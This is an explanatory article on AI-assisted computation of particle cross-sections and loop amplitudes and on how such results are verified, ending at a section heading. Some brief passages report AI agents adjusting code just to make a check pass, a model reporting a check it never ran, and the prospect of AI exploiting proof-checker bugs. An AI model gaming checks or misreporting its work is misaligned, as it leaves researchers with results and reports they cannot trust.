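# Using AI to compute particle cross-sections and other calculations too costly for people, and how the results are checked

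## What is a cross-section, and why does computing one become too costly?

Particle physicists test their theories by colliding particles and counting what comes out. To predict the count, they need a cross-section, the effective target area that measures how likely a given outcome is. This area is not the physical size of the particles. The same electron and positron have one cross-section for turning into a pair of muons and another for turning into hadrons (particles made of quarks), and both change with energy. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁸ square metres, and many interesting processes have cross-sections of a billionth of a barn (a nanobarn) or far less. The expected number of events is the cross-section multiplied by the luminosity, a measure of how many chances to collide the machine has provided per unit of area.

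Theorists have known for decades how to compute cross-sections in principle. The main obstacle is the size of the calculation, which grows so fast with the number of particles and the desired precision that many calculations were never started. Since 2025, language models and other machine-learning systems have carried out some of this work. How impressive that is depends on which part of the work was too large for people to do.

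### From a theory to a number

A theory here is a list of particles and the ways they can interact. Physicists use it to compute a scattering amplitude, a complex-valued function of the particles' energies and momenta whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. *Tales of 1001 Gluons* (2016) sets out the textbook method as an algorithm: draw every Feynman diagram for the given external particles, translate each diagram into a formula by fixed rules, and add the formulas. To get the cross-section, physicists then square the size of the sum and integrate over phase space, meaning all the directions and energies with which the outgoing particles can leave. Protons are made of quarks and gluons (together "partons"), so calculations involving them also need the share of momentum that each parton carries, which physicists have to fit to data.

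The simplest case to work with numbers is an electron and a positron that annihilate into a muon and an antimuon. (A muon is a heavier relative of the electron.) At tree level, the lowest order of the approximation, a single diagram matters at moderate energies: the electron and positron merge into a photon, and the photon turns into the muon pair. Each end of the photon line brings a factor of the electric charge e, so the amplitude is proportional to e² and its square to e⁴. If the energy is high enough to neglect the particles' masses, averaging over the incoming spins and summing over the outgoing ones leaves e⁴(1 + cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the incoming electron and the outgoing muon. *UV and IR divergence-free calculation of the vertex function* (2022) goes through the steps and arrives at the cross-section per unit of solid angle:

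dσ/dΩ = e⁴(1 + cos²θ) / (64π²s)

Here s is the square of the total energy. The factor 1 + cos²θ means that muons come out along the beam line twice as often as at right angles to it. Integrated over the whole sphere, it gives 16π/3, and the cross-section becomes e⁴/(12πs). In the units particle physicists use, e² equals 4πα, where α is the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. So

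σ = 4πα² / (3s)

The Particle Data Group (PDG), the collaboration that compiles the field's reference values, lists a fuller angular formula in *Cross-section formulae for specific processes* (2002). The formula's extra terms for the Z boson contribute almost nothing at 10 GeV.

At a total energy of 10 GeV, s is 100 GeV², and with α = 1/137.036 the formula gives 2.23 × 10⁻⁶ in units of 1/GeV². Multiplying by the conversion constant in PDG (2026), 0.3894 GeV² millibarn, gives about 0.87 nanobarn. A collider that has delivered a million inverse nanobarns of luminosity should have produced about 870,000 muon pairs. Physicists use this standard formula as a yardstick, and PDG's *Plots of Cross Sections and Related Quantities* (2022) shows the measured rate of hadron production divided by it.

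But the formula is a poor predictor of what a real collider produces. At 10.58 GeV, the energy of two colliders built to study heavy quarks, it gives 0.776 nanobarn. *Tau and muon pair production cross sections in electron-positron annihilations* (Banerjee, Pietrzyk and colleagues, 2007) gives the full cross-section as 1.147 ± 0.005 nanobarn, almost 50% higher. Most of the gap comes from radiation. An incoming electron can emit a photon before it meets the positron. The collision then happens at a lower energy, where the 1/s in the formula makes muon pairs more likely. When Banerjee and colleagues excluded events with muons close to the beam line or with most of the energy radiated away, the first order of radiation added about 11% and the next order about 0.7%.

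### Loops, and how fast they grow

Those corrections are the first terms of a series. Besides radiating real photons, particles can emit photons and reabsorb them, and these are never detected. The diagram for such a process contains a closed loop. The momentum in the loop can take any value, so the calculation must integrate over all possible values. The loop order is the number of loops, and each additional one makes the approximation more precise but requires far more computation.

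Squaring the amplitude mixes the orders. As van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics*, write it, with M₀ for the tree amplitude and M₁ for the one-loop amplitude,

|M|² = |M₀|² + 2 Re(M₀M₁*) + |M₁|² + …

The first correction is thus a product of tree and one-loop amplitudes. Physicists must add to it the tree-level process with one extra particle in the final state. Each piece is infinite, because the extra particle can have arbitrarily low energy or travel in exactly the same direction as another, and the infinities cancel only when the two pieces are added. The result is called next-to-leading order (NLO). The next order, which includes two-loop amplitudes, is next-to-next-to-leading order (NNLO).

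In the muon example the series shrinks quickly because α is small. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks, gluons and the strong nuclear force, has a much larger coupling, and nearly everything at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) involves it. *Computational challenges for multi-loop collider phenomenology* (Febres Cordero, von Manteuffel and Neumann, 2022) estimated that predictions accurate to 15–20% need at least NLO in QCD, and that getting below about 7% generally takes NNLO. The LHC's high-luminosity upgrade requires predictions accurate to about 1%, even for production of the rare Higgs boson. The terms also don't always shrink as expected. For two photons scattering off each other, *Light-by-light scattering at three loops in massless QCD and QED* (2026) found the second correction as large as the first at every point it considered.

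There are two ways for a calculation to grow. One is to add particles. *Scattering Amplitudes in the Yang-Mills sector of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2023) tabulates the tree diagrams for two gluons that collide and produce n gluons:

| Outgoing gluons | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree diagrams | 4 | 25 | 220 | 2,485 | 34,300 | 559,405 | 10,525,900 |

The other is to add loops. The gluon counts below come from *High-precision scattering amplitudes for LHC phenomenology* (2023), and the quark counts come from *Three-loop helicity amplitudes for four-quark scattering in massless QCD* (2021).

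| Process | Tree | One loop | Two loops | Three loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gluons to two gluons | 4 | 81 | 1,771 | 48,723 |
| A quark pair to a different quark pair | 1 | 9 | 158 | 3,584 |

Calculating with diagrams by hand becomes impractical beyond five-particle processes, according to *Unitarity and On-Shell Recursion Methods for Scattering Amplitudes* (2008). The tables show how much work this one method takes, and other methods can take far less. The number of tree diagrams for N gluons in total grows roughly as N to the power N−3. A recursive method computes each recurring group of diagrams once and reuses it, so the number of multiplications grows only as N⁴. Going from five outgoing gluons to six multiplies the work by at least 13 with diagrams and by 1.7 with recursion. On this basis, *The NLO multileg working group* (2008) considered the numerical calculation of tree amplitudes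 a solved problem. A better algorithm can remove a computational burden that seems unavoidable, which is one reason to apply AI to the algorithms.

No equally complete solution exists for loops. Standard programs handle one loop more or less automatically, but van Beekveld and colleagues note that automation drops off significantly beyond that, and that in practice QCD calculations stop short of ten outgoing partons. Huss, Huston and colleagues (2025) report in *Les Houches 2023* that, at the start of 2025, NNLO results existed for essentially all the relevant processes with one or two outgoing particles and for several with three. Results at the next order existed only for benchmark processes with a single outgoing particle, such as a Higgs boson.

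Calculations of amplitudes, which are only one ingredient of a cross-section, have gone somewhat further than calculations of full cross-sections. *High-precision scattering amplitudes for LHC phenomenology* lists the limits reached for QCD with massless particles: five loops with two external particles, four loops with three, three with four, two with five, and one with six. The two numbers add to seven in each case, so each extra particle has meant one fewer loop. Calculations with massive particles are harder. *Three-Loop QCD Corrections to Scattering Amplitudes of a Higgs Boson* (2026) provided the three-loop corrections for a Higgs boson with three partons. *NNLO QCD predictions for $t\bar t W$ production at hadron colliders* (2026) needed only two loops for a pair of top quarks with a W boson, but still had to drop some terms, with an estimated loss of 2.5% in accuracy. It describes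 the calculation as pushing the available methods to their limits.

Two cases go far beyond this, both for special reasons. Theorists have computed the electron's magnetic moment, which measures how strongly an electron responds to a magnetic field, to five loops, with 12,672 diagrams. It is a single number that does not depend on energies or angles. In planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, a simplified, highly symmetric relative of QCD that is used to test methods and does not describe nature, theorists had computed certain amplitudes through eight loops before the AI-assisted nine-loop result, mostly by avoiding the integrals.

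### Four different costs

A calculation may be "too costly for people" because of quite different obstacles: the algebra, the loop integrals, the numerical sampling or the human labour.

The algebra begins with thousands of diagrams, each of which expands into many terms. Much of this turns out to be waste. *Light-by-light scattering at three loops in massless QCD and QED* reports large expressions in the middle of the calculation but remarkably compact formulas at the end, and Febres Cordero and colleagues treat such simplicity as well known. Physicists must still work through the large intermediate expressions or find a way to avoid them. The worst stage is usually integration-by-parts reduction, which rewrites a large set of loop integrals exactly in terms of a small set called master integrals. In *Speeding up Analytic Calculations in Theoretical Particle Physics via Machine Learning*,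 Wilhelm (2026) describes a typical reduction from about 100,000 integrals to about 100, which takes terabytes of memory and a million processor hours.

Theorists then have to evaluate the master integrals. According to McLeod, Capuano and colleagues (2026), in *The Disordered Universe 2025*, the integrals that come up in physics are often too difficult to evaluate directly. This is partly because, with more loops and more masses, logarithms and their well-studied generalisations no longer suffice, and theorists have to use functions whose properties they must work out as they go. Where formulas fail, they use numerical integration. The survey by Febres Cordero and colleagues includes calculations for a Higgs boson with a jet, and for pairs of Higgs bosons, that kept the full effect of the top quark's mass. These took a median of two hours, and up to two days, for one configuration of the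 outgoing particles. Each calculation used around 10,000 hours on graphics processors.

Even when the amplitude is fast to evaluate, it must still be integrated over final states. For n outgoing particles the integral has 3n − 4 dimensions, which is two for the muon pair and twenty for eight particles. With eight particles, a grid with ten points in each direction would need 10²⁰ evaluations. Physicists instead use Monte Carlo, which estimates an integral or simulates events by random sampling. Its error falls as one over the square root of the number of points, whatever the dimension, so each extra decimal digit takes a hundred times as many points. The cancelling infinities add to the work because the program must sample the regions near them very finely. Febres Cordero and colleagues found that NNLO calculations with three outgoing particles used between a few hundred thousand and a million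 core hours. The longest calculations in their survey, one order higher for a single outgoing particle, used about ten million.

Using too few sample points can also produce a wrong answer that looks like a mistake in the physics. Two independent five-loop calculations of the electron's magnetic moment disagreed on the part from diagrams without electron loops, giving 7.604 and 6.824, a gap of nearly five standard deviations. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, split that part into 389 pieces and compared them one by one. No single piece differed significantly, but in 98 pieces with a common structure the tiny differences tended to have the same sign and added up. Recomputing those pieces with many more sample points brought the total to 6.800 ± 0.128 and resolved the disagreement, which suggests that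 both groups had the right formulas.

People outside the field tend to overlook how much human labour these calculations take. The projects that Febres Cordero and colleagues surveyed each took two to five years of PhD and postdoc time, on top of more than a decade spent developing the underlying methods. Much of that time goes into writing code, keeping conventions consistent between programs and hunting for a lost sign or factor of two. This is also the work whose price has fallen fastest. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a physicist whose doctoral thesis had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation; Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced its core in ten hours. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished theory problems in a benchmark, each about a day's work for a leading expert, at an average computing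 cost of under three dollars per problem. Neither case is specifically about cross-sections, but both concern well-defined calculations, and computing a cross-section is a very well-defined one.

Suppose an AI system produces a three-loop amplitude that no group has published. If the obstacle was the two years of work it would take a postdoc, the result shows that the system can follow a known method accurately through a very long calculation, which a person could in principle also have done. If the obstacle was memory, the system either found a shorter method or used a bigger machine. A shorter method would be more useful than the amplitude itself, because other people could use it on other processes. If nobody knew how to do the integrals, the system either contributed some mathematics or guessed, and a guess needs a different kind of check.

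### What AI does in these calculations

In 2022, Febres Cordero and colleagues wrote that machine learning had made no significant impact on multi-loop work. In August 2026, Wilhelm listed five machine-learning papers on integral reduction alone from the previous two years. AI now plays four roles in the field, which correspond only roughly to the four computational demands.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writes and executes code, reads the output and decides the next step. Given a known method, it does the work the postdoc did, so it reduces the human labour. It also makes the same kinds of mistakes as the postdoc, such as using a wrong convention or dropping a term, and a long calculation gives it many chances to make them.

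A model can instead guess the general formula from simple cases or from part of the answer. This may work because final answers are often much shorter than the calculations behind them. A good guess avoids both the algebra and the integrals, but it is of little use until somebody proves it or tests it on cases the model was never given.

AI can also look for a more efficient algorithm and leave the exact calculation to ordinary software. In integral reduction, for instance, there are infinitely many valid equations to choose from, and the choice determines how long the solution takes. Because all the equations are valid, a bad choice wastes computer time but doesn't corrupt the result. Wilhelm calls such problems "hard to calculate but easy to check" and sees this as the reason to use machine learning on them. This role overlaps with the agent's, since one of the three systems Wilhelm describes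 for choosing equations is itself a language-model agent.

In their last role, networks help with the numerical work, as surrogates or samplers. A surrogate is a network trained to approximate a slow exact function, such as an amplitude that takes minutes per point. The approximation introduces an error that researchers have to measure and control. A sampler only proposes points for the Monte Carlo program to evaluate. The program divides each point's contribution by the probability that the sampler proposed it, so a poor sampler makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift it, as long as the sampler covers every region that contributes.

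## How can a result be checked if nobody can redo it by hand?

Many results in particle physics can be checked quickly without repeating the calculation, just as long division can be checked by multiplying the answer by the divisor. Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, describes closed formulas for loop integrals as "hard to produce and easy to check". BootLoops is a collection of programs that Claude, Anthropic's language model, runs and extends. To find a formula, Claude must work out which functions can occur in it and determine as many as a thousand unknown coefficients. Schwartz can then test the formula against the integral's values at just a few points, which numerical programs can compute to any precision without knowing the formula.

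Schwartz accepts a formula if it agrees with an independent numerical value to at least 30 digits, at points not used to derive it. Thirty integrals with one to four loops have passed this test, and Schwartz found no earlier calculation for fifteen of them.

The shortcut doesn't work when the result is a single number, such as the five-loop coefficient for the electron's magnetic moment, because there are no other points at which to test it. Physicists had to recompute part of that coefficient to resolve the disagreement over it.

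### Random points and finite fields

Much of the algebra in an amplitude consists of rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials in the particles' energies and momenta. Two programs can give the same coefficient in forms that look different. Expanding both forms and comparing them term by term can be impractical, because a polynomial of degree 1000 in five variables, the number needed for five massless particles, can have about 8.5 trillion terms. Inserting the same random numbers into both forms and checking whether the results match takes far less computation.

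Decimal numbers are awkward for this because rounding makes it hard to tell zero from a very small number. Exact fractions avoid rounding but can grow to thousands of digits. Programs therefore often work in a finite field, which means picking a prime number p and keeping only the remainder of every result after division by p. With p = 7, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 2, and 3 × 5 gives 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. The arithmetic is exact, and every number stays smaller than p.

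Now clear the denominators and subtract one form from the other. If the forms are equal, the difference is zero at every point. If they are not, it is a nonzero polynomial, and a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros among the p elements of the field. A random point therefore fails to reveal the error with a probability of at most d/p. For degree 1000 and the prime 2³¹ − 1, this is

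1000 / 2,147,483,647 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁷

or about 5 in 10 million. A second random point reduces it to about 2 in 10 trillion. The same bound holds for several variables, with d as the total degree. (Mathematicians call this the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, after a different Schwartz.)

The bound holds only if the points are random, so whoever wrote the formula should not choose them. A polynomial can be nonzero in ordinary arithmetic but zero everywhere in the field if all its coefficients are multiples of p, which is a reason to repeat the test with another prime. Remainders can't represent logarithms and similar functions, so those parts of an amplitude need high-precision decimals like those Schwartz uses. Agreement to 30 digits is very strong evidence, though Schwartz points out that it is not a symbolic proof.

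More seriously, the test only compares two expressions, so if both programs started from the same wrong rule for a diagram, their results will agree at every point and for every prime.

### Properties every correct amplitude must have

Often there is no second expression to compare with, so physicists test the result against properties that follow from the theory. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) describes how Claude agents computed conversion factors needed for simulations of weak quark decays, at one and two loops. It lists both the checks and the errors they exposed.

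One such property is gauge invariance. Theorists describe a photon's polarisation by a vector, and adding a multiple of the photon's momentum to that vector makes no physical difference. If they replace the vector with the momentum itself, the amplitude must therefore be zero. When a photon scatters off an electron, there are two diagrams at tree level, one in which the electron absorbs the incoming photon first and one in which it emits the outgoing photon first. After the replacement, one diagram gives some expression X and the other gives −X, so the sum is zero unless somebody has left out a diagram or got the relative sign wrong.

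But the sum is still zero if the whole amplitude is too large by a factor of two. The test also doesn't detect when a set of diagrams is missing if that set is gauge-invariant by itself, such as all the diagrams with one closed quark loop.

In loop calculations, the redundancy appears as an arbitrary parameter, ξ, in the formula for a gluon travelling between two points. Fixing ξ at a convenient value shortens the algebra, but then nobody can check that ξ cancels. Lundstrum kept ξ as a symbol and required the infinite terms to be independent of it after removing a known factor for the quark fields.

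The infinities provide a check of their own. Theorists usually compute loops in 4 − 2ε dimensions, where infinities appear as "poles", terms like 1/ε that blow up as ε goes to zero. When the infinities come from low-energy and collinear particles, theorists can predict the poles from the lower orders. Carrôlo, Chicherin and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*, write the finite part of a two-loop amplitude as

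H⁽²⁾ = lim (ε → 0) [A⁽²⁾ − I⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ − I⁽²⁾A⁽⁰⁾]

where A⁽⁰⁾, A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾ are the tree, one-loop and two-loop amplitudes, and I⁽¹⁾ and I⁽²⁾ are universal factors that theorists already know. If a pole survives the subtraction, something is wrong. Very many diagrams contribute to the poles, so this check is good at finding a lost diagram or a wrong sign. It is blind to mistakes in the finite part. Somebody could add 5 to A⁽²⁾ and every pole would still cancel.

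Lundstrum applied four checks to the poles in the one-loop calculation, including a comparison with published values, and each revealed a problem. Claude had mixed algebra in four dimensions with algebra in 4 − 2ε dimensions. It had also used different treatments of γ₅, a matrix that distinguishes left-handed from right-handed particles, in different steps. Each treatment can be valid on its own, but mixing them causes errors, and the mixing is hard to notice when reading the code one step at a time.

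The finite part of the two-loop calculation also needed checking. By dimensional analysis, it can grow at most as the square of the charm quark's mass. Testing this revealed that Claude had used two notations for the mass in different sets of diagrams.

Symmetries are easier to test. Exchanging two identical gluons must leave the physics unchanged, and many amplitudes have further symmetries that relate one group of diagrams to another. These checks expose swapped labels and forgotten permutations, but they cannot detect a wrong answer that has the same symmetry as the right one. For example, the tree-level muon formula contains the factor 1 + cos²θ, which stays the same if θ becomes 180° − θ, but so does the incorrect factor 1 + 2cos²θ. A symmetry check is also useless if the program produced half of the terms by applying the symmetry to the other half.

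A new result must also agree with the lower orders. The strength of the QCD coupling depends on a reference scale μ that the theorist is free to choose, and a physical prediction must not depend on this choice. Call the coupling a, and suppose that it changes with the scale as da/d(ln μ²) = −ba². For a collision at energy Q, consider the series

1 + a + a²(r + b ln(μ²/Q²))

When ln μ² increases by a small amount δ, the second term falls by ba²δ and the logarithm adds ba²δ, so the two changes cancel up to terms of order a³. The lower order thus determines the coefficient of the logarithm, and a new calculation has to reproduce it. But the lower order does not determine r, which is the reason for doing the calculation. Lundstrum faced the same limit, because the one-loop results predicted the coefficients of 1/ε² at two loops, but the 1/ε terms had to be checked against the literature.

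### Soft and collinear limits

Amplitudes simplify when one particle carries almost no energy (the soft limit) or when two particles travel in almost the same direction (the collinear limit). In both limits, the amplitude splits into a universal factor and an amplitude with one fewer particle, which theorists usually already know.

The tree amplitudes for gluons show this neatly. When gluons 1 and 2 have one handedness and all the others have the opposite one, the amplitude for six gluons is, up to constants,

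A₆ = ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩⟨56⟩⟨61⟩)

Here ⟨ij⟩ is a complex number that depends on the momenta of gluons i and j. Its squared size is 2EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ), with the two energies and the angle between the gluons, so it goes to zero if either gluon becomes soft or if they become parallel. The five-gluon formula follows the same pattern, with ⟨51⟩ closing the chain. Dividing one by the other gives

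A₆ / A₅ = ⟨51⟩ / (⟨56⟩⟨61⟩)

The ratio of the six-gluon amplitude to the five-gluon one is exactly the universal factor for a soft gluon 6 between its neighbours 5 and 1. For most amplitudes, this is true only in the limit where gluon 6's energy goes to zero. Comparing the ratio with this factor reveals wrong powers in the denominator. It also checks the size of the six-gluon amplitude against that of the five-gluon one, so it detects a wrong factor of two, which a gauge-invariance check would miss.

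Checking a result against known limits gives very little information about the region between them. Suppose a variable x runs from 0 to 1 and the correct limit is known at each end. For example, x could be the share of energy that one of two particles carries. If a proposed answer is wrong by cx(1 − x), the error vanishes at x = 0 and x = 1, so the answer passes both checks however large c is. At x = 1/2, it is off by c/4.

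In 2005 Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov proposed a formula, meant to hold at every loop order, for a class of amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, a simplified relative of QCD. The formula had the right soft and collinear limits for any number of particles, but in 2008 a numerical calculation of the two-loop six-gluon amplitude gave a different result. The formula lacked a function that goes to zero in those limits, so checking them could not reveal the error.

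Carrôlo and colleagues leave open the general question of how far off a candidate can be elsewhere if it is right in all the relevant limits. They suggest that an answer could lead to good approximations built from the limits alone.

### Spare constraints

The same toy example shows the difference between determining an answer and confirming it. Suppose a physicist believes that the answer is a quadratic function of x but doesn't know its three coefficients. The limits at x = 0 and x = 1 give two equations, which leave only the c of the error term undetermined. A known value at x = 1/2 fixes c. The formula now matches all three known values, but this is no evidence that it is right, because some quadratic passes through any three such values. Only a fourth value could show that the answer isn't quadratic.

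That fourth value is a spare constraint, a condition left over once the others have fixed all the unknowns. If the physicist uses it to determine another coefficient, it can no longer serve as a check. In general, determining n unknowns takes n independent conditions, and only additional conditions can expose a mistake.

To find the part of the two-loop amplitude for six gluons in QCD that contains the most complicated functions, Carrôlo and colleagues wrote it as a general combination of allowed functions with 2,412 unknown coefficients. Some terms had denominators that vanish where the amplitude should be finite, so they required the functions multiplying those terms to vanish there too. They also required the amplitude to behave correctly when two or three gluons become collinear. Exactly one solution met these conditions. If the list of allowed functions were wrong, one would expect the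 conditions to contradict each other and leave no solution, so Carrôlo and colleagues treat the existence of a solution as strong evidence that the result is right.

This is a good argument, but not every condition counts towards it. Nobody had known the corresponding two-loop factors for three collinear gluons, and the same calculation determined them. Any part of the three-gluon conditions used to find those factors could not also test the result. The new factors do predict part of another amplitude, in which two gluons produce a Higgs boson and two more gluons, and a separate calculation of that amplitude would be a real test.

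Conditions can also overlap, so a long list of passed tests can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests. For example, if a formula is symmetric under swapping x and 1 − x, then passing at x = 0 guarantees passing at x = 1, so the two limits amount to one check.

Agents make this bookkeeping harder. When a check fails, an agent changes its code and tries again, so the check helps to shape the answer that eventually passes it. How much this weakens the evidence depends on the repair. Removing an inconsistent convention from hundreds of terms leaves little freedom to force agreement, but inserting a factor of two just to make the check pass makes the check meaningless. (A model may also report a check it never ran, as happened in a QCD calculation described later.) In Lundstrum's one-loop work, the pole checks guided the repairs, so the better evidence comes from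 a collaborator who did the same calculation without Claude. The two sets of results were first compared after the repairs and agreed completely, so nobody had adjusted either to match the other.

### What counts as independent?

Independent recomputation can catch almost any error, including those in the finite part and in the region between the limits, but it misses errors that both calculations share. Suppose each of two programs is wrong in 1 case out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 case out of 10,000, and even then they will usually disagree. But if half of each program's errors come from a common source, such as a formula that both programmers copied, the programs agree on a wrong answer in about 1 case out of 200.

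If two programs written by the same model agree, that may be weak evidence that the result is correct. Lundstrum found that Claude made very few typing or algebra mistakes, and that problems arose when it filled gaps in the instructions with a wrong assumption. Given the same vague instructions twice, a model could easily make the same assumption both times. Asking for the second program in another language wouldn't help much, because the model makes the assumption before it writes the code. Two human teams have a similar problem if they take a formula from the same paper.

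The checks in BootLoops are only partly independent. Claude wrote or extended many of its programs, but Schwartz also kept two public ones for numerical integration because they share no code with the others. The test values come from a separate integration-by-parts reduction, but one numerical method, auxiliary-mass flow, supplies most of them as well as many of the values used to fit the formulas. A systematic fault in that method could affect both. The best protection against this is that fifteen of the thirty integrals had already been published, and all fifteen agree with the published results.

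A clear recent case of shared errors comes from software that checks mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called its kernel verifies every step. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one expression, while nanoda inspected it but had a different bug that let it through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had adapted that part of the code from the kernel.

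The copied code reproduced the original mistake, while the separately written code had a different one. The false proof passed both programs because it relied on both mistakes at once. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 assumes that nobody is looking for a proof like this, and an AI system trained to pass every checker might find one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) has not yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, but describes a short spike in the number of such bugs discovered as models became good at finding them.

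Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had passed. De Moura concludes from the same incident that second checkers are worthwhile, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and nanoda's had already been fixed in the current version. That is fair, but the protection depended on whether a user had installed the latest update.

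### What a proof checker can and cannot verify in physics

If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. After the bugs of 2026, Lean's developers began shipping four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision, together with a proof of its consistency (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Another, a translation of con-leche into Rust, guards against faults in Lean's compiler, because Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same faults.

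Models have also become much better at writing the proofs. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 college-level physics statements, and the best one proved 35% of them. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that physicists can largely leave the proof to AI once they have written the statement correctly. It also reports that AI is weaker at choosing definitions, where no compiler can detect a wrong choice.

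The main collection of physics in Lean is Physlib, a merger of the earlier PhysLean with a library on quantum information. Contributors pick a starting point, as the writer of a physics paper would, and prove what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms.

This has already exposed an error that ordinary checking had missed for twenty years. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a standard result from a widely cited 2006 paper to Physlib. The paper deals with a popular extension of the Standard Model that has two Higgs fields instead of one, and asks when the potential energy of these fields has a lower bound. The potential has the form

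V = K₀J₂ + K₀²J₄

where K₀ measures the overall size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on their "direction". If J₄ is positive and J₂ negative, the lowest value in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). Every direction can have a finite lowest value while these values sink without limit from one direction to the next. A correct condition therefore has to demand one bound for all directions at once. Tooby-Smith constructed a potential that satisfies the 2006 condition but has no lower bound, and verified this in Lean.

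The error probably does little practical damage, since it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. But this was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalise, and Tooby-Smith had picked it because it seemed likely to be correct. Any two groups that relied on the theorem would also have made the same error in the affected cases, so comparing their results would not have revealed it.

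Formal work on quantum field theory is still some way from collider predictions. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quantum field in four dimensions and proves that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The field is free, meaning that its particles never interact, so there are no collision cross-sections to compute. The project *lgt* contains a proof that a version of Yang–Mills theory on a grid has a mass gap (its lightest excitation has a nonzero mass) when the coupling is strong, far from the regime in which the grid approximates continuous space. Krippendorf and colleagues count quantum field theory among the fields likely to benefit first, because its derivations are long and sometimes contested. They also cite a formal proof that Monte Carlo estimates converge under stated assumptions, which limits the probability of a large error but doesn't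 make any individual estimate exact.

The most ambitious result so far is OpenAI's proof of October 2026 that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without quarks, exists in four dimensions. A committee of experts reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee formulated stronger tests, which the proof passed.

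It is easy to state a theorem incorrectly in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean code existed could have assumed so.

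A physics statement can lose its meaning when it is translated into Lean. *FormalScience* (2026) includes a statement from quantum mechanics about the operator ½(q − ip)(q + ip). In quantum mechanics the order of q and p matters, and the product equals ½(q² + p² − 1) in suitable units. The Lean version treats q and p as ordinary complex numbers, so the −1 disappears, and Lean cannot detect the error. In another example, the source defines potential energy through an integral of the electric force, but the Lean theorem states only that q(φ − 0) = qφ, which Lean accepts with a proof that just subtracts zero.

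Even when the formal statement is faithful to the theorem, the written argument remains unverified, because the formal proof may take a different route. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch is acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters more to a physicist who wants to reuse the written derivation for another process.

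Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system being studied. Lean can check only the first. It can't check whether a calculation of top-quark production started from the right interactions, or whether neglecting a mass was reasonable. Only measurements can show whether the theory describes nature.

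Krippendorf and colleagues recommend testing definitions in much the same way that physicists test amplitudes. They suggest proving that a new definition has the expected symmetries, special cases and limits, since a wrong definition is unlikely to have all of them by coincidence. For instance, a formal definition of the cross-section for muon pairs should give 4πα²/(3s) at tree level when the masses and the Z boson's contribution are negligible. Krippendorf and colleagues consider AI well suited to generating such tests.

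## How can an amplitude be found by elimination instead of direct calculation?

Physicists can find an amplitude using the same symmetries and known limits that they use to check a finished one. In this method, called the bootstrap, they write down every function the amplitude could be and eliminate those that violate a condition. If only one candidate remains, it is the amplitude, and they have found it without drawing a diagram or computing a loop integral. The six-gluon QCD calculation with 2,412 unknown coefficients was an example, but the method has gone furthest for six-particle scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, where it reached eight loops before an AI helped with the ninth.

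Elimination works only if the right function is among the candidates. McLeod and colleagues say that these calculations rely on knowledge of, or educated guesses about, the function's type, symmetries and singularities, and on separate calculations of its limits. A wrong guess often leaves no solution, but it can also lead to a wrong function that meets every condition.

### A bootstrap with four unknowns

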